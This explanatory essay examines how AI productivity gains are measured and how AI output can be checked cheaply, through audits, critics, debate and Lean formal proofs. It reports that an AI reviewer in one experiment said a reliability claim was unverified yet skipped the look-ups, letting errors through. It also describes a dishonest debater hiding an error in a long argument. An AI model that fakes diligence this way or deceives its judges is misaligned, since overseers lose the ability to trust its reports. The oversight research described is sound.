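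Projects in the endorsed languages produced more code, and the least active contributors made 43.5 percent more commits (saved sets of changes). Proposed changes needed 2.4 percent more rework before the projects accepted them. The core developers, who do most of the reviewing, reviewed 6.5 percent more code and made 19 percent fewer commits. Anyone who studied only the least active contributors would have seen a large gain and missed the core developers' lost output.

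The extra reviewing probably doesn't explain all of that loss. A developer who already spent half the week on reviews would need only about another 3 percent of the week to review 6.5 percent more code, unless each review took longer. Xu and colleagues knew which languages Copilot endorsed but not who used it, and the tool is now very old. Commits are a count of output, so the fall doesn't prove that the core developers' work became less valuable.

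### When rejected work rejoins the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a mathematical model to show how repairs affect a team with a steady stream of tasks. In their main example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft but misses an error in 15 percent of them, and each missed error later takes about 2.33 hours to repair. The average human time per task is

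0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours

If researchers counted only the time before hand-over, they would report a 50 percent saving from AI. The true saving is 15 percent, and it would disappear if reviewers missed errors in more than about 21 percent of drafts.

The average also hides how uneven the work has become. Most AI-assisted tasks take half an hour, but a few take several hours and hold up everything behind them. If T is the human time a task takes and λ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, a standard result from queueing theory gives

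average wait = λ × E[T²] / (2 × (1 − λ × E[T]))

E[T] is the average of T, and E[T²] is the average of its square, which a few very long tasks can raise a lot. When tasks arrive at a rate of 0.5 an hour, they wait an average of 33 minutes if the team works by hand and 42 minutes with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the team is close to overload, so even a small saving per task greatly shortens the wait, from 5 hours by hand to 3.1 hours with AI. The waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour.

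Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI can make tasks faster and the workflow slower. Their example supports this only weakly, because it counts only the wait before the team starts a task. When one task arrives every two hours, adding the working time gives about 93 minutes from arrival to completion, with or without AI. They also chose the numbers for illustration rather than measuring a real team. The simpler point, that a 50 percent time saving can shrink to 15 percent once repairs are counted, doesn't depend on the queue.

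The model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one example, as risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, the reviewer goes from skipping drafts with less than an 11 percent chance of error to skipping any with less than 33 percent. This lets the team finish more tasks this week, so its measured output doesn't fall while more errors get through.

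### Following projects over time

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's records, and most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file but had been growing in similar ways, to estimate how much the adopters' development differed from what it would have been without Cursor.

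| | First month | Average over all months after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 55% more | 3% more, which could be chance |
| Lines of code added | Three to five times as many | 29% more |
| Warnings from automatic code analysis | – | 30% more |
| Code complexity | – | 42% more |

The gains in speed were significant only in the first two months. Warnings and complexity (a score for how hard code is to follow) stayed high. If He and colleagues had stopped after one month, they would have reported a large increase in speed and seen little sign that it wouldn't last.

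It is less clear why the gains faded. He and colleagues estimate that complex code with many warnings slows later work, but complexity would have had to roughly triple, or warnings to increase fivefold, to cancel Cursor's effect. The actual increases were far smaller. They think the gains also faded because many developers became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. Projects continued to produce more in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. If most people gave up on the tool, the long-run average is a poor measure of its effect on those who kept using it.

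The increase in warnings came mainly from the projects having more code, and a warning isn't necessarily a defect. Complexity did rise by about 9 percent beyond what that growth explained. The study covers volunteers using tools from 2024 and 2025, so companies with compulsory reviews may have had different results.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) extends this to more independent coding agents over six months. Only projects that had not already been using AI in their code editors kept a gain in speed. Code complexity and warnings rose in both groups, even where the gain was weak or negative.

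Xia and Miller also examined whether repair work builds up as AI writes more of a project's code. When the AI-written share of a project was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8 percent higher. The increase was about the same for corrections made by people. If a fifth of commits were corrections to begin with, that would raise the share to about 21 percent, a small change in any one month that could add up as AI comes to write most of a project.

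Other evidence points the opposite way. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 files written by AI agents and 508 written by people in the same 100 projects for at least six months. In the first month, the AI-written files had about half as many changes as the human-written files. Over the whole period, they had 181 bug fixes, compared with 284 for the human-written ones.

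Sawada and colleagues suggest that the AI-written code may have been stable, that developers may have avoided code they found hard to understand, or that nobody was using some of the files. People made 83 percent of the later changes to the AI-written files, so most of the upkeep still took human time. Sawada and colleagues counted whole new files, which may be easier for AI to write, while Xia and Miller followed individual lines, including those added to existing code.

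### How studies can understate a gain

Methods that miss the time lost to late errors can also miss the time saved by preventing them. An assistant that catches a worker's own mistakes may be worth having even if it doesn't make the task faster. Suppose it prevents two defects per hundred tasks, and each would have taken 1,000 minutes to deal with. That saves an average of 20 minutes a task, but researchers who only time the tasks would miss it. Those who also counted defects after three months would find a gain of only about 3 minutes a task, because only 15 percent of the prevented defects would have surfaced in the unaided work by then.

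Lijo's review of earlier experiments includes a 2025 study by Goh and others in which physicians took about two minutes longer per case with AI but scored 6.5 points higher for their reasoning. Researchers measuring only time would have concluded that the tool failed.

AI also lets people do work they wouldn't otherwise have done. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, only one of 44 respondents said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly. Much of it helped engineers understand a problem and never led to code in the company's records, so counting commits would miss it.

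It is hard to measure the gain from work that people would not have done without AI. Suppose an analysis would take an engineer ten hours by hand, which is too long to be worth doing, but takes two hours with AI. A survey might record eight hours saved, even though the engineer would never have spent the ten. If the engineer was right that the analysis was worth more than two hours of work but less than ten, the real gain is between zero and eight hours. Surveys of hours saved will probably overstate this gain, and experiments with a fixed list of tasks omit it.

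Short studies may also measure people before they have learned to use the tool. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that gains depend on this learning and on whether an organisation changes its goals, incentives and division of work to suit AI. They offer no new data, but the electrification of factories is a good precedent. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. Many of the benefits came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

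A company that spends a year redesigning its work around a new technology has higher costs and no extra sales, so its measured productivity falls even though it is building something valuable. When the new methods later produce results, measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Engineers who spend this month writing better tests for AI-generated code would also look unproductive, because the benefits come later.

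Some evidence suggests that such preparation helps. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that software projects with written instructions for AI agents stored beside their code lost less quality after adopting agents. However, these projects may have been better organised from the start.

Late errors may also become quicker to fix. If a newer AI model reduces the time lost to each defect in the earlier example from 1,000 minutes to 400, the loss of 12 minutes per task becomes a gain of 6. Such a reduction is plausible for a missing definition in a program, but a newer model would do little for a company that has already entered the wrong market.

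These effects are all real, and the evidence seems strongest for quality and new tasks. Learning and reorganisation are harder to assess because people can use them to explain almost any disappointing result. A manager who expects later gains should be able to say when they will come and what should improve before then, such as review time per accepted change.

### Studies that could settle it

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) came closer than most studies to measuring the effect of late errors, because it followed the code to the next developer who worked on it. Its 151 participants were nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. In the second, different developers each received one of those solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

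In the first phase of an experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers who used AI took a median of 30.7 percent less time. In the second phase, different developers extended the code, and there was no significant difference between AI-assisted and unaided code in how long this took or in the quality of the result. If AI had merely shifted work from the first developers to the second, extending the AI-assisted code should have taken longer. Any such effect was too small for this experiment to detect.

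The second phase of the study is stronger because it used random assignment. In the first phase, regular AI users had an estimated speedup of 55.9 percent, which fits the argument about learning, but they may have differed from the others in ways besides practice. The tools dated from late 2024 and did not write whole programs on their own. Nobody ran the finished application for a year, so the experiment couldn't detect faults that appear only in use.

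A stronger study would give AI tools to randomly chosen teams on different dates and follow all of them for about two years. It would record the hours of everyone who touched the work, including reviewers and whoever handled complaints. Before starting a task, each team would note whether it would do the task without AI. Auditors would then check finished work from both groups without knowing which had used AI, as Lijo recommends, so the researchers wouldn't have to wait for hidden faults to surface.

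If early measurements overstate the gain, it should shrink as the researchers add colleagues' hours and the defects that the auditors find. Staggering the dates when teams start using AI would help to test the opposite claim, that early measurements understate the gain. The researchers could compare teams that had used AI for a year with teams just starting on the same models. Any advantage the experienced teams had in new work would come from learning and reorganisation rather than better AI.

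Such a study would be large. Suppose 5 percent of unaided work contains a serious defect and AI raises this to 8 percent, which gives the same three extra defects per hundred as the earlier example. Auditors would need to check about 1,060 tasks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. METR's trial had 246 tasks in total.

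Auditing 2,120 tasks at half an hour each would take about 1,060 hours, which a large company could manage. For hard-to-check tasks, an audit can take as long as the work. If each task took ten hours, the audits would take more than 21,000 hours, or over ten years of one person's time. Auditors of a market forecast would also have to wait for the outcome.

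## Making a check cheaper

An auditor who spends ten hours on a task may use most of that time looking for errors that aren't there. Finding errors faster would shorten both audits and everyday checks.

Lijo's model of checking suggests how much this matters. Suppose a worker needs κ minutes on average to find an error in a draft that contains one. The error takes R minutes to repair if the worker finds it, and costs c minutes later if nobody does. Checking pays only if the AI's error rate is above

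q† = κ / (c − R)

If κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85 percent. In this model, a worker who checks for the ideal length of time also misses an error in 0.85 percent of drafts, whether the AI is wrong 5 or 10 percent of the time.

| Situation | Ideal checking time | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong 10% of the time | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| AI wrong 5% of the time | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
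| AI wrong 10% of the time, errors twice as quick to find | 7.9 minutes | 0.42% |

Halving the AI's error rate saves time, but just as many errors get through. Halving the time it takes to find an error saves slightly more time and halves the number that get through. These results come from a model in which the worker knows the AI's error rate. Few people do, so the exact figures matter less than the comparison.

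### Splitting the work and linking it to evidence

A long document is easier to check if an AI splits it into separate claims and links each one to the passage, record or line of code behind it. The person then only has to compare each claim with its evidence, and several people can share the job. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, the prompt set the time for looking up a figure at three minutes, so checking the nine figures in a brief would take 27 minutes. If a link to the exact line in the filing cut each look-up to 30 seconds, checking all nine would take four and a half minutes.

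But a document can fail as a whole even when nearly all its parts are right. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on work that accounting firms give to junior auditors. The agents filled in workpapers, which are spreadsheets that record what evidence an auditor examined and what it showed. Claude Opus 5.5's workpapers met 95.8 percent of the individual criteria, but only 69.2 percent of the workpapers met every criterion.

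Some agents added figures to a table without noticing that the column total would now include them. Comparing each new figure with its source would not reveal the mistake, which was in the total.

A link can also lead to the wrong kind of evidence. Some agents confirmed what customers owed with a report of cash receipts that the client had prepared. Even if the figures match, an auditor wants the bank statement because the client's report could be wrong or falsified. Other agents opened only the most obvious document and concluded that a detail was unavailable when a fuller record contained it. Links help a checker confirm which documents the agent used, but the checker still has to know whether those were the right ones.

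Adding supporting material doesn't always make work easier to check. Huang and colleagues found that agents wrote too much about how they had reached their answers, often in sentence fragments and badly formatted cells, and didn't state clearly what the evidence showed. This made the workpapers harder to review.

### Tests and rubrics prepared in advance

Someone who knows the field can prepare a test or rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) once, and then software or a less experienced person can apply it to many drafts.

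Auditors spent just over 1,100 hours preparing *FinancialAuditBench*, or about 24 hours for each of its 45 workpapers. An auditor could complete a workpaper by hand in an estimated two to twelve hours, so this much preparation wouldn't be worthwhile for checking just one. But eleven models completed every workpaper eight times, for a total of 3,960 attempts, which works out to about 17 minutes of preparation per attempt. The rubrics alone took less, because the 1,100 hours also include work on the records of six fictional companies and on the correct answers.

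The rubrics have about ten criteria per workpaper, and Huang and colleagues warn that a workpaper can pass and still contain errors that the criteria don't cover. They also left out parts of the workpapers where the companies' records were incomplete or inconsistent. A real auditor would have to sort those parts out.

Even a good rubric needs updating. Accountants revised these rubrics after applying them to several models' answers and finding criteria that were unfair or too easy to get around. A company that writes a rubric for today's drafts may have to revise it when a new model makes different mistakes.

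### Running the task again

Without an answer key, a person can have an AI do the same task several times and investigate only where the answers differ. This is cheap for the audit workpapers. Each one took Claude Opus 5.5 about 11 minutes and cost about $3.30, so eight attempts at one workpaper cost about $26.

All eight attempts passed on 20 of the 45 workpapers, and all eight failed on six. On the other 19, some passed and some failed, so comparing them could have alerted an auditor to a problem. The six consistent failures are more worrying because, if the attempts made the same mistake, their agreement would look like confirmation.

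How much a second attempt helps depends on how often the two fail together. If each fails with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

chance that both fail = q² + ρq(1 − q)

Claude Opus 5.5 failed 31 percent of the time. Two attempts at the same workpaper both failed 21 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 9.5 percent expected if failures were unrelated, which implies a correlation of about 0.54. When one attempt failed, another also failed about two thirds of the time. Two failed attempts don't always contain the same error, so comparing them may still reveal one.

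Checking output with a different company's model should help, but perhaps less than people expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Five models may all repeat an outdated sales figure if it appears all over the web.

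Checking work in several ways is probably better than repeating the same request. Anthropic reports that when Claude produced a new result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, it had other AI agents review the proofs, look for counterexamples, search 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and prove it again from scratch. Those agents could still all miss the same error. Two of the company's mathematicians also examined the work, and Claude and another employee produced a version that software could check.

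### AI critics that point to an error

An AI critic points out possible errors in a draft. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) gives the example of a large program with subtle bugs. If the critic names a line and an input that makes it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug much faster than they could have found it. The specialists in *DeepFact* similarly improved when AI checkers disputed their verdicts.

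The programmer still has to decide whether each objection is right, because AI critics sometimes report errors that don't exist. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that people working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs in code as the critic did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent ones. So the people helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

A critic that finds nothing may have missed something, and a long list of confirmed bugs can make people too confident that it found them all. Leike suggests testing this by planting flaws in real answers, then giving reviewers either the original or the flawed version, with or without the critic's help. The share of planted flaws they find shows how much the critic adds. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, a problem Leike acknowledged in an earlier experiment with summaries.

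The evidence for a bug can also be hard to check. If a critic supplies a complicated test case, someone has to confirm that the test is correct, perhaps with help from another AI. Leike hoped that people could build a chain of assistants this way, but said that knowing when to trust them was a core unsolved problem.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong, as some of the disputed SciFact answers were. Suppose a physicist compares an AI's answers to 50 calculations with solutions that colleagues worked out by hand, and five don't match. When the physicist rechecks those five, some of the mistakes may turn out to be in the colleagues' solutions.

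Disagreement between an AI and an answer key is therefore a good reason to check both. This takes little work when the two usually agree, because an expert has only a few disputes to settle. But checking only the disagreements will miss cases where the AI and whoever wrote the key made the same mistake.

### Leaving the review to an AI

A company could save employees more time by having an AI do the whole review and correct the draft. But Lijo's AI reviewer missed wrong figures in 22.5 percent of briefs when its prompt gave the error rate as 3 percent instead of the actual 30 percent.

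The reviewer could find these errors but let them through when it skipped optional look-ups. When Lijo fixed the number of look-ups, the reviewer caught 32 percent of the planted errors with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine.

A warning made little difference. When Lijo repeated the test with an instruction to treat claims about the draft's reliability as unverified, wrong figures still got through in 17.5 percent of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the AI described the 3 percent figure as unverified but looked up nothing. A manager who read only its comments might have thought it was being careful. Requiring all nine look-ups and checking the software's record of them would have been safer.

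*FinancialAuditBench* also tested AI reviewers. Each reviewer had to correct the same 45 completed workpapers, which came from randomly chosen models, without changing what was already right. Only 28.9 percent of the workpapers passed before review.

| Model | Workpapers that pass after its review | Workpapers that pass when it starts from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.2% | 69.2% |
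| Grok 4.6 | 46.7% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3% | 43.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 28.9% |

All ten reviewers raised the average pass rate, though some workpapers got worse. Even after the best reviewer's changes, more than a third of the workpapers still failed, and a person would not have known which ones.

Several of the stronger models did worse when they reviewed another model's draft than when they did the whole task themselves. They may have accepted errors in the draft that they would not have made themselves. Each model reviewed each workpaper only once, so chance could explain the gap for any single model. Still, when a full attempt costs a few dollars, it may be better to have a strong model redo the work without seeing the draft and then compare the two versions.

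### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI on questions they couldn't answer alone. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, so the judge would only need to settle the points in dispute.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judges saw only the debate. Software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who saw neither the story nor a debate.

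The answers to those questions were in the story, so an honest debater could often find a passage that supported them. Other disputes have no such passage. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described another problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake in it. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to say which step fails. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and would have to go through the whole argument to be sure of finding it.

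A judge may also favour the more persuasive side. In the experiments on British policy, a model's persuasiveness depended more on how many claims it made than on how many were accurate. Giving both sides the same word limit would reduce this bias, but it would not reveal a fact that both sides overlooked, such as a fourth competitor in the market.

### How formal proof replaces reading

A formal proof lets a computer check every step. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms (basic assumptions) and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A mathematician can therefore accept the result without reading the proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

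The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how slow review by mathematicians can be. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians reviewed it intensively, and after two months one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles took about a year to get around it, partly with Richard Taylor's help. Lean's kernel would have rejected a Lean version of the proof with that gap.

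People seldom used this kind of check for major theorems because writing the formal version took so long. Human proofs rely on earlier papers and skip steps that readers can fill in, but a Lean proof has to include those steps and any earlier results that nobody has formalised yet. AI agents have now formalised two of the most demanding proofs in mathematics. Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry.

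| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof | 129 pages | About 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles |
| Time taken to formalise it with AI | 11 days | 24 days |
| Length in Lean | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |

Dozens of AI agents worked on each project. According to Anthropic's technical report, people working on Fermat's theorem occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics or Lean code apart from the one-line statement of the goal. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed the agents on the classification.

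Axiom's project also found mistakes in the published proof, which specialists had relied on for decades. Most were minor, such as typing errors and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that the project found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different route.

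Running the check can still require a powerful computer. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes that he ran out of memory when he tried to check the Fermat proof on his own machine. Anthropic let him use a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Such a machine is expensive by the standards of office computing, but using it costs far less than having experts read 13 million lines.

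### Trusting the proof checker

Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that an older version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

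In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues from this case that extra checkers add little, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that the main one had accepted. However, nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug when Lean's was discovered, so the current version of nanoda would presumably have rejected the proof. A false proof is still less likely to pass two independent checkers than one, provided that people keep both up to date.

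Lean now comes with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of consistency. The proof covers the checking method, but the software that turns con-leche into a working program could still contain bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche can check Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line main library, in about 100 seconds. The independent checkers can't yet handle the largest proofs efficiently. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

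Users also need to check which axioms a proof uses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, nonsensical proof that appeared in Lean with check marks beside it. The proof depended on an extra axiom that made Lean accept the results of compiled code, and a bug made one of those results wrong. Lean can list a proof's axioms in seconds. Anthropic's Fermat proof uses only the three standard ones.

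### Whether the theorem says what its author meant

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that it is the statement somebody meant to prove. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk. Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Nobody could prove that version, so an author would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If such a statement required a, b and c to be positive whole numbers smaller than 1, it would be true because no such numbers exist. Lean would accept a proof of it, even though the proof wouldn't help settle Fermat's problem.

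The statement of Fermat's theorem took little work to check. Anthropic used software to confirm that its version of the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, which human experts check carefully. The statement of the classification is harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional groups on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof works, presumably because a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false. Reading 5,600 lines would still take far less time than reading 43.1 million.

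A Lean file can also cover less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, Xena reports. One paper claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, so a reader who assumed it did would have misunderstood what the code was meant to verify.

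The written proof may also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written argument. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem still holds. But someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its steps still has to check it.

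A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result matters. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's version, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians had already accepted the theorem for three decades. Somebody has to work out how a new theorem relates to what people already know and whether it helps with anything else.

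### Where checks become cheap and where they don't

These methods help most when a person can state exactly what a correct answer must do. Mathematics is the clearest case, but formal proof can also cover software with a precise specification, as con-leche shows. For ordinary code, good tests and a critic that supplies working examples can replace much of the work of reading the code. If a clinic hasn't decided which parents may see a child's records, no tool can prove that its program gives access to the right ones.

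Figures, quotations and calculations are also good candidates, because a link can take the checker straight to the evidence. But links make only part of a document faster to check. Suppose the analyst needs 27 minutes to check the brief's nine figures and an hour to survey the market for missing competitors. Links cut the time for the figures to four and a half minutes but don't shorten the survey, so the total falls from 87 minutes to 64.5, or by about a quarter.

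The audit workpapers show a similar imbalance. Across all eleven models, AI agents passed 94.5 percent of the workpapers that test whether a set of journal entries is complete, which take an auditor two to four hours. They passed only 7.6 percent of the revenue workpapers, which take eight to twelve hours. Auditors therefore have the most reason to check the AI's work where it would take longest to redo.

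The best of these methods for finding omissions is probably to have several AI systems search separately, without seeing the draft. But if none of them finds a missing study or competitor, the draft may still have left one out, because similar searches can miss the same things.

When experts disagree about what a good answer looks like, a rubric makes checking faster by holding the checker to one of their standards. That works for a sales report when the company knows what it wants from one. But deciding what the company wants may be a large part of writing a strategy, and an AI that grades drafts against a hastily written rubric can quickly approve a plan for the wrong goal.

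Debate and critics can expose weak assumptions in a forecast before anyone acts on it. A spreadsheet or even a formal proof can establish that a new factory will make money if demand grows by 5 percent a year, but the owners still have to wait to find out whether demand grows that fast.

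## Relying on AI output without checking every piece

Most people can't check the work of their doctor, their accountant or the engineer who designed the bridge they drive across. They rely on the expert's record and licence, on being able to sue, on an occasional second opinion, and on choices they can undo later. An organisation that can't check every AI output could try the same methods, though some depend on facts about human experts that aren't true of software.

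A manager who can't check every report from a new employee can check a few closely, and can audit an AI the same way. The AI audit is more useful in one respect. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so many companies with the same kind of task could share the results, whereas reviewing one accountant's work tells a manager little about the next accountant.

### When to stop checking everything

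Lijo's threshold, q† = κ / (c − R), is the error rate below which a worker should stop checking each output. Here κ is the minutes it takes to find an error, R the minutes to repair it and c the minutes lost if it is missed. If a share q of outputs contain an error, the first minute of checking finds one with a probability of about q/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. On average, that minute saves more time than it takes only if q(c − R)/κ is more than 1, which means q has to be above q†. Later minutes save less on average, because the longer a checker looks without finding an error, the less likely it is that there is one.

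When κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, a company needs evidence that its AI is wrong less than about 0.85 percent of the time before it stops checking. If the error rate were exactly this threshold, q†, the chance of k audited outputs all being right would be (1 − q†)^k. That chance falls to 5 percent when k is 352, so a company that fully checks 352 outputs and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below q†.

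Good systems will often fail this test. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5 percent is well below the threshold but has only a 17 percent chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. Even at 0.1 percent, the chance is 70 percent. A company has to plan about 560 audits to allow for one error and about 740 to allow for two.

In one case from Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, audits did justify ending full checks. At the costs set in the prompt, a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong. Ruling out an error rate that high takes about 67 audits that find no errors. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own, which puts its error rate on such briefs below 2.1 percent. When a stronger model checked every line of 20 drafts, it found nothing to correct, and drafting and checking together cost 2.2 times as much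 as having the stronger model write the briefs alone.

Until the audits are done, it is safer to check too much than too little. In Lijo's model with κ = 5, a worker who overestimates the reliability of a frequently wrong AI by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes per task, while one who underestimates it by the same factor loses 7 minutes.

A company that uses audits to pick which tasks no longer need checking can also overestimate the AI's accuracy on those tasks. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time on every kind of task, and the company audits ten outputs of each kind. On more than a third of the kinds, at least nine outputs will be right by luck, and the company would record an average success rate of about 93 percent for those. Lijo proposes using half of the audits to choose the tasks and the other half to estimate their error rates.

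### Auditing work that is hard to check

The table compares the brief with two longer analyses. In both analyses, an error takes an average of five hours to find and an hour to repair, and a full audit means redoing ten hours of work. These figures, and the half hour for auditing a brief, are illustrative.

| Task | Cost of an escaped error | Error rate at which checking stops paying | Clean audits needed | Total audit time |
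|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short brief | 10 hours | 0.85% | 352 | 176 hours |
| Long analysis | 100 hours | 5.1% | 58 | 580 hours |
| Long analysis behind a large investment | 1,000 hours | 0.5% | About 600 | About 6,000 hours |

The ordinary long analysis needs fewer audits than the brief because its threshold is higher, but that is only because checking it takes so long. At that threshold, one analysis in twenty contains a serious error, and the company loses an average of five hours per analysis to these errors. It would be right not to check every analysis, but it should use the AI only if doing so saves more than five hours per analysis.

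For the investment analysis, 6,000 hours is more than three years of one person's work. A company that commissions ten such analyses a year would also need 60 years to collect 600. If the analysis includes a five-year forecast, an auditor who redoes it only produces a second forecast and still has to wait to see whether either one is accurate.

A new model could arrive before the company finishes its audits, since 58 long analyses take 29 weeks at two audits a week. The company can still get some use from the old audits by giving the new model the same tasks and comparing its answers with the auditors'. This works less well if the auditors' answers are in the new model's training data, or if several answers would be acceptable. The company also has no stored answers for a new kind of task, and hundreds of correct profit figures don't show that an AI can judge where a market is heading.

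### Utah's staged permission to prescribe

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them daily after they go out. This second stage runs up to the 500th prescription, according to Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

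If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, Utah can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3 percent. If the first 500 are all correct, the limit falls to 0.6 percent. But Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with just over 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases, so the reviewers may well disagree with several of the first 100 and perhaps 20 of the first 500. Two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams for the same patient, so a disagreement is not always an error. The counts will be hard to interpret unless the reviewers decide beforehand which disagreements matter and find out how often doctors disagree with each other.

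Weekly samples detect common errors much better than rare ones. If a physician reviews 20 prescriptions a week and 5 percent of all prescriptions are wrong, each sample has a 64 percent chance of including at least one error. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, the physician will probably never see a dangerous one. Utah deals with this risk by letting the AI choose only from pre-approved treatments applied to the skin and having it refer severe cases to a doctor. Patients can also stop using a cream, and will usually know within a few months whether it works.

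Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), which would pay for about two minutes of a physician's time at an illustrative $150 an hour. This suggests that the business depends heavily on reaching the later stages.

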